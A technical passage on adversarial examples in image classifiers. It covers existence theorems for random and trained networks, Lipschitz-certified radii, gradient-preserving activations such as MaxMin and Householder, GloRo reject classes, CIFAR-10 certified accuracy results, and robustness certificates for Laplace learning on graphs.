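Extreme depth also removes the adversarial examples, but it is equally useless as a defence. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with at least $d^3$ sufficiently wide layers, where $d$ is the input dimension, computes an almost constant function with high probability. For CIFAR-10, that means about 29 billion layers. A network of any depth that gives each of two labels to a sizeable share of a high-dimensional sphere must have adversarial examples near most points. Montanari and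 Wu add that a single gradient step may no longer find these examples in very deep networks.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) covers convolutional networks. For odd activation functions, such as tanh, only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any width, depth and weights. The proof uses the fact that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so each label covers half of the rotated versions of a picture. In high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. However, $d$ is now the number of channels at each position in the input, and the theorem needs it to be even and large. A colour photograph has three channels, so the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary first layer that reads the pixels.

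### What training changes

Networks often start training from random weights like these, so no ordinary activation function makes them robust before training. Trained networks need a separate analysis. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

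The training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other. There is a robust network for such data, which gives each training input its own hidden unit. Each unit is active for its own input and off for the others, so changing a label takes a perturbation proportional to $\sqrt d$. But once gradient flow classifies all the training data correctly, it converges to a network in which a single perturbation changes the label of every training input when subtracted from one class and added to the other. With $m$ training inputs in two balanced classes, the length of this perturbation is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is proportional to $d$, the length doesn't grow with $d$.

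CIFAR-10 doesn't meet the conditions, because it has far more training images than pixel values and its images are not nearly orthogonal. But in experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation changed almost all labels in datasets with many more than $d$ examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proved a similar result for data in well-separated clusters, where the trained network classifies new data well but is not robust.

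For clustered data, a different activation function may help. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider $K$ clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles, with each cluster belonging to one of two classes. A ReLU network tends to learn only the average direction of each class. Its score is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in +}\mu_k\cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\in -}\mu_k\cdot x\Big),$$

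where $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. An attacker can move the input slightly away from every centre of its own class and slightly towards every centre of the other. The many small contributions add up, and a total change of $1/\sqrt K$ is enough. With 100 clusters, that is 0.1.

Their alternative raises the response of each unit to a power $p$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

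This makes weak responses much weaker, which encourages units to line up with individual clusters. If they do, spreading the change over many clusters no longer helps, and the attacker has to move the input halfway to a centre of the other class. That takes a change of about 0.71, regardless of the number of clusters.

The theorem applies to two classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that training produces these classifiers (for powers of 3 or somewhat more), and support this with partial proofs and experiments. They also report much better robustness for shallow networks on real data. The theory doesn't cover deep networks trained on photographs, which are a much harder case.

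### A guaranteed radius

None of this rules out robust networks, and for some networks we can prove that a particular prediction is safe. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of logits, and suppose that $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ in the $L_2$ norm. The lead of class $c$ over class $j$ is the dot product of $F(x)$ with a vector that has a 1 for $c$, a −1 for $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, so a perturbation $\delta$ can change the lead by at most

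$$\sqrt 2\,\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt 2\,L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The label therefore can't change while $\|\delta\|$ is smaller than the certified radius

$$R(x) = \frac{F_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}F_j(x)}{\sqrt 2\,L}.$$

Suppose $L = 1$ and the two highest logits are 2.0 and 1.5. The certified radius is $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$, or about 90/255. No attacker can change the label by altering one pixel value by 0.35, or all 3,072 values by 1.6/255. The certificate doesn't depend on any attack, so gradient masking can't inflate it.

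Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate guarantees only that the label is stable. If the network misclassifies an image, it gives the same wrong label throughout the certified radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least $\epsilon$. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

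Other methods also give guarantees. An exact verifier searches for a counterexample, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the search can take impractically long on a large network. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote, whereas the Lipschitz certificate needs only one run. The smoothing guarantee also holds only with high probability.

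A useful radius requires a small proven bound $L$. With AlexNet's bound of 790,000, even a lead of 10 gives a radius of only 0.000009. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, often by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

### Why ReLU wastes part of the radius

A constant of 1 is only an upper limit on how steep the network can be, so the certified radius can be much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. Suppose that a network with two classes computes one score, which is zero at the boundary. With a constant of 1, the certified radius equals the score. A picture at a distance of 1 from the boundary then gets a certified radius of 1 if the score rises by 1 per unit of distance, but only 0.03 if it rises by 0.03.

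ReLU makes the score too flat because it removes the gradient of every unit with a negative input, and later layers cannot make up for the loss because they may not stretch distances. If half the units are off and the gradient has equal components, each ReLU layer shortens the gradient by a factor of $1/\sqrt 2$, which leaves 3% of its length after ten layers. A ReLU network can avoid this by keeping the important units switched on, but those units then act linearly.

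For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value $|z|$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. But keeping the Lipschitz constant of both weight layers at 1 requires scaling each by $1/\sqrt 2$, so the network outputs only $|z|/2$.

MaxMin avoids the loss. It takes the values of a layer in pairs and puts the larger one first:

$$(a,b) \mapsto \big(\max(a,b),\,\min(a,b)\big).$$

MaxMin sorts a pair of values. Given $z/\sqrt2$ and $-z/\sqrt2$, it returns $|z|/\sqrt2$ and $-|z|/\sqrt2$, and output weights of $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ then give exactly $|z|$. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. Sorting only rearranges the values, so the gradient keeps its length as it passes back through the activation. Like k-WTA, these functions compare values within a layer, but they discard nothing, and they have no jumps because two values are equal at the point where they swap places.

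Householder activations replace the swap with a general reflection. For a group of values $z$ and a learned vector $v$ of length 1, the function is

$$z \mapsto \begin{cases} z & \text{if } v\cdot z > 0,\\ z-2(v\cdot z)\,v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A reflection preserves length, and the two cases give the same output where $v\cdot z = 0$. With $v = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the reflection swaps the two values, which gives MaxMin again. Learning $v$ allows a different line of reflection for each pair.

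N-activations act on one value at a time. Their graph has the shape of an N, rising with slope 1, falling with slope −1 between two learned points $\theta_1 \le \theta_2$, and rising again:

$$z \mapsto \begin{cases} z-2\theta_1 & \text{if } z\le\theta_1,\\ -z & \text{if } \theta_1<z<\theta_2,\\ z-2\theta_2 & \text{if } z\ge\theta_2.\end{cases}$$

The slope is always 1 or −1, so this function also preserves the gradient's length. The second bend lets a network represent some functions of a single variable that MaxMin networks can't.

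*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), the most recent large design, uses a still simpler function, a variant of the absolute value that is closely related to MaxMin. If we describe a pair of inputs by its sum and difference, MaxMin keeps the sum unchanged and takes the absolute value of the difference. An orthogonal weight matrix can convert between the two descriptions, so the simpler function can have much the same effect as MaxMin.

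### Distance neurons and a "reject" output

For the $L_\infty$ norm, the corresponding radius is half the lead divided by $L$. But limiting the sum of an ordinary unit's absolute weights to 1 leaves little more than a weighted average of the inputs. Distance-based neurons replace the dot product altogether:

$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i-w_i| + b$$

By the triangle inequality, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\epsilon$. This holds for any weights, and therefore for any stack of such layers. The neuron is already nonlinear, so it needs no activation function. To certify a picture at 8/255, the top class score must exceed the runner-up by 16/255, or about 0.063. The drawback is that only the input with the largest difference affects the output, so the gradient has a single non-zero entry. Training usually starts with a softer norm that involves all the inputs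 and gradually sharpens it into the maximum.

GloRo networks change the output function instead. They add a "reject" class to the usual ones. If $c$ is the class with the highest logit, the reject logit is

$$F_{\text{reject}}(x) = \max_{j\ne c}F_j(x)+\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon.$$

The network gives the label $c$ only if the logit for $c$ is higher than the reject logit, which is exactly the condition for a certified radius greater than $\epsilon$. In the example with logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the reject logit is 1.9 at an $\epsilon$ of 72/255, so the network accepts the picture. At 108/255, the reject logit is 2.1, so the network rejects the picture.

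A rejected picture counts as a mistake during training, so ordinary cross-entropy training on the extended list of classes encourages large leads and a small $L$. Two accepted pictures with different labels must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, because the lead must fall from more than $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ to less than $-\sqrt2L\epsilon$ between them. An attacker who changes an accepted picture by at most $\epsilon$ can still push it into the reject class, but can't give it another label.

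### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, a Lipschitz network with orthogonal layers. The table compares it with STAPS and SABR, two methods for training networks whose outputs a verifier can bound, and with the top RobustBench entry for $L_\infty$.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Attack limit | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
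|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6% | $L_2$, 36/255 | – | 70.6% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | $L_2$, 72/255 | – | 57.2% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | $L_2$, 108/255 | – | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 68.8% | – |
| STAPS | 79.8% | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| BRONet | 81.6% | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 21.0% | – |
| SABR | 52.0% | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 35.7% | 35.3% |
| Top RobustBench entry | 93.7% | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 73.7% | – |

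At 8/255, SABR's certified accuracy is less than half of the 73.7% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack, and its natural accuracy is 42 points lower. But the upper and lower limits on SABR's robust accuracy are only 0.4 points apart, so a better attack could hardly change the result. A better attack could still lower the 73.7%, because that figure has no proven lower limit.

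BRONet's $L_2$ certificates also give some protection in the $L_\infty$ norm. Changing all 3,072 values by 1.9/255 gives an $L_2$ distance just under 108/255, so at least 42.5% of the test images are safe from such changes. At 2/255, attacks left 68.8% accuracy. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere between these figures, because the certificate may understate robustness and the attacks may miss some adversarial examples.

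The BRONet paper attributes the limited radii to a lack of capacity, which prevents Lipschitz networks from learning large leads. Larger networks may help. Hu and colleagues scaled LipNeXt to between one and two billion parameters, and its results kept improving with size. They report higher natural and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier Lipschitz networks, and up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at an $L_2$ limit of 1.

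### Certifying Laplace learning

Laplace learning, the harmonic extension that GLL uses and WNLL modifies, has its own robustness theorem. In *Robust Certification for Laplace Learning on Geometric Graphs*, Thorpe and Wang (2021) consider an adversary who may move every point in the graph by up to $r$ without changing the known labels. They ask how large $r$ must be before some value $u(x)$ changes by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Because all the points can move at once, the analysis also covers attacks on a whole batch.

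Let $N$ be the number of points, $d$ now the number of features, $\beta$ the share of points with labels, and $s$ the distance over which the graph links points. For small $s$, the theorem guarantees that if $r \le c\sqrt\beta\,s$, then no value changes by more than

$$\delta = \frac{Cs}{\sqrt\beta}\log\frac{\sqrt\beta}{s},$$

with probability at least $1-CN\exp(-cN\beta s^d)$. In the proof, the solution stays close to the true label function both before and after the attack, so the two solutions can't be far apart. With two classes, the predicted label is then stable except in a region whose probability is at most proportional to $\delta$.

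Thorpe and Wang also compare the method with a nearest-neighbour vote. With 10,000 points, half of them labelled, their guarantee needs around 18 neighbours per point, while the existing guarantee for the vote needs around 300, ignoring constants. But only their guarantee limits $r$. They suggest the theorem could help explain why WNLL made deep networks more robust.

That explanation has several gaps:

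- The points must be independent samples from a smooth density that is positive throughout a bounded region of the $d$-dimensional space. Features that lie on a thin surface or in separate clusters violate this.
- The label function must change gradually, and the guarantee applies only away from the edge of the region.
- The probability is close to 1 only if $N\beta s^d$ is well above $\log N$. With 50,000 labelled points and 64 features, $s$ would have to be at least about 0.88 in a region of unit size, again ignoring constants. Almost every point would then be a neighbour of every other, although the theorem requires $s$ to be small.
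- Nobody can calculate a radius for a particular picture from the theorem, because it doesn't give values for $c$ and $C$.

Even without these gaps, the theorem would apply to movements of the features, whereas an attacker changes pixels. As with the $m/L$ bound, a guarantee for feature movements up to $r$ covers only pixel changes up to $r/L_h$, where $L_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network that computes the features. If a designer put the graph layer on top of a network with a constant of 1, the guarantee would cover pixel changes up to the full $r$, but that network's features would still have to meet the theorem's assumptions.
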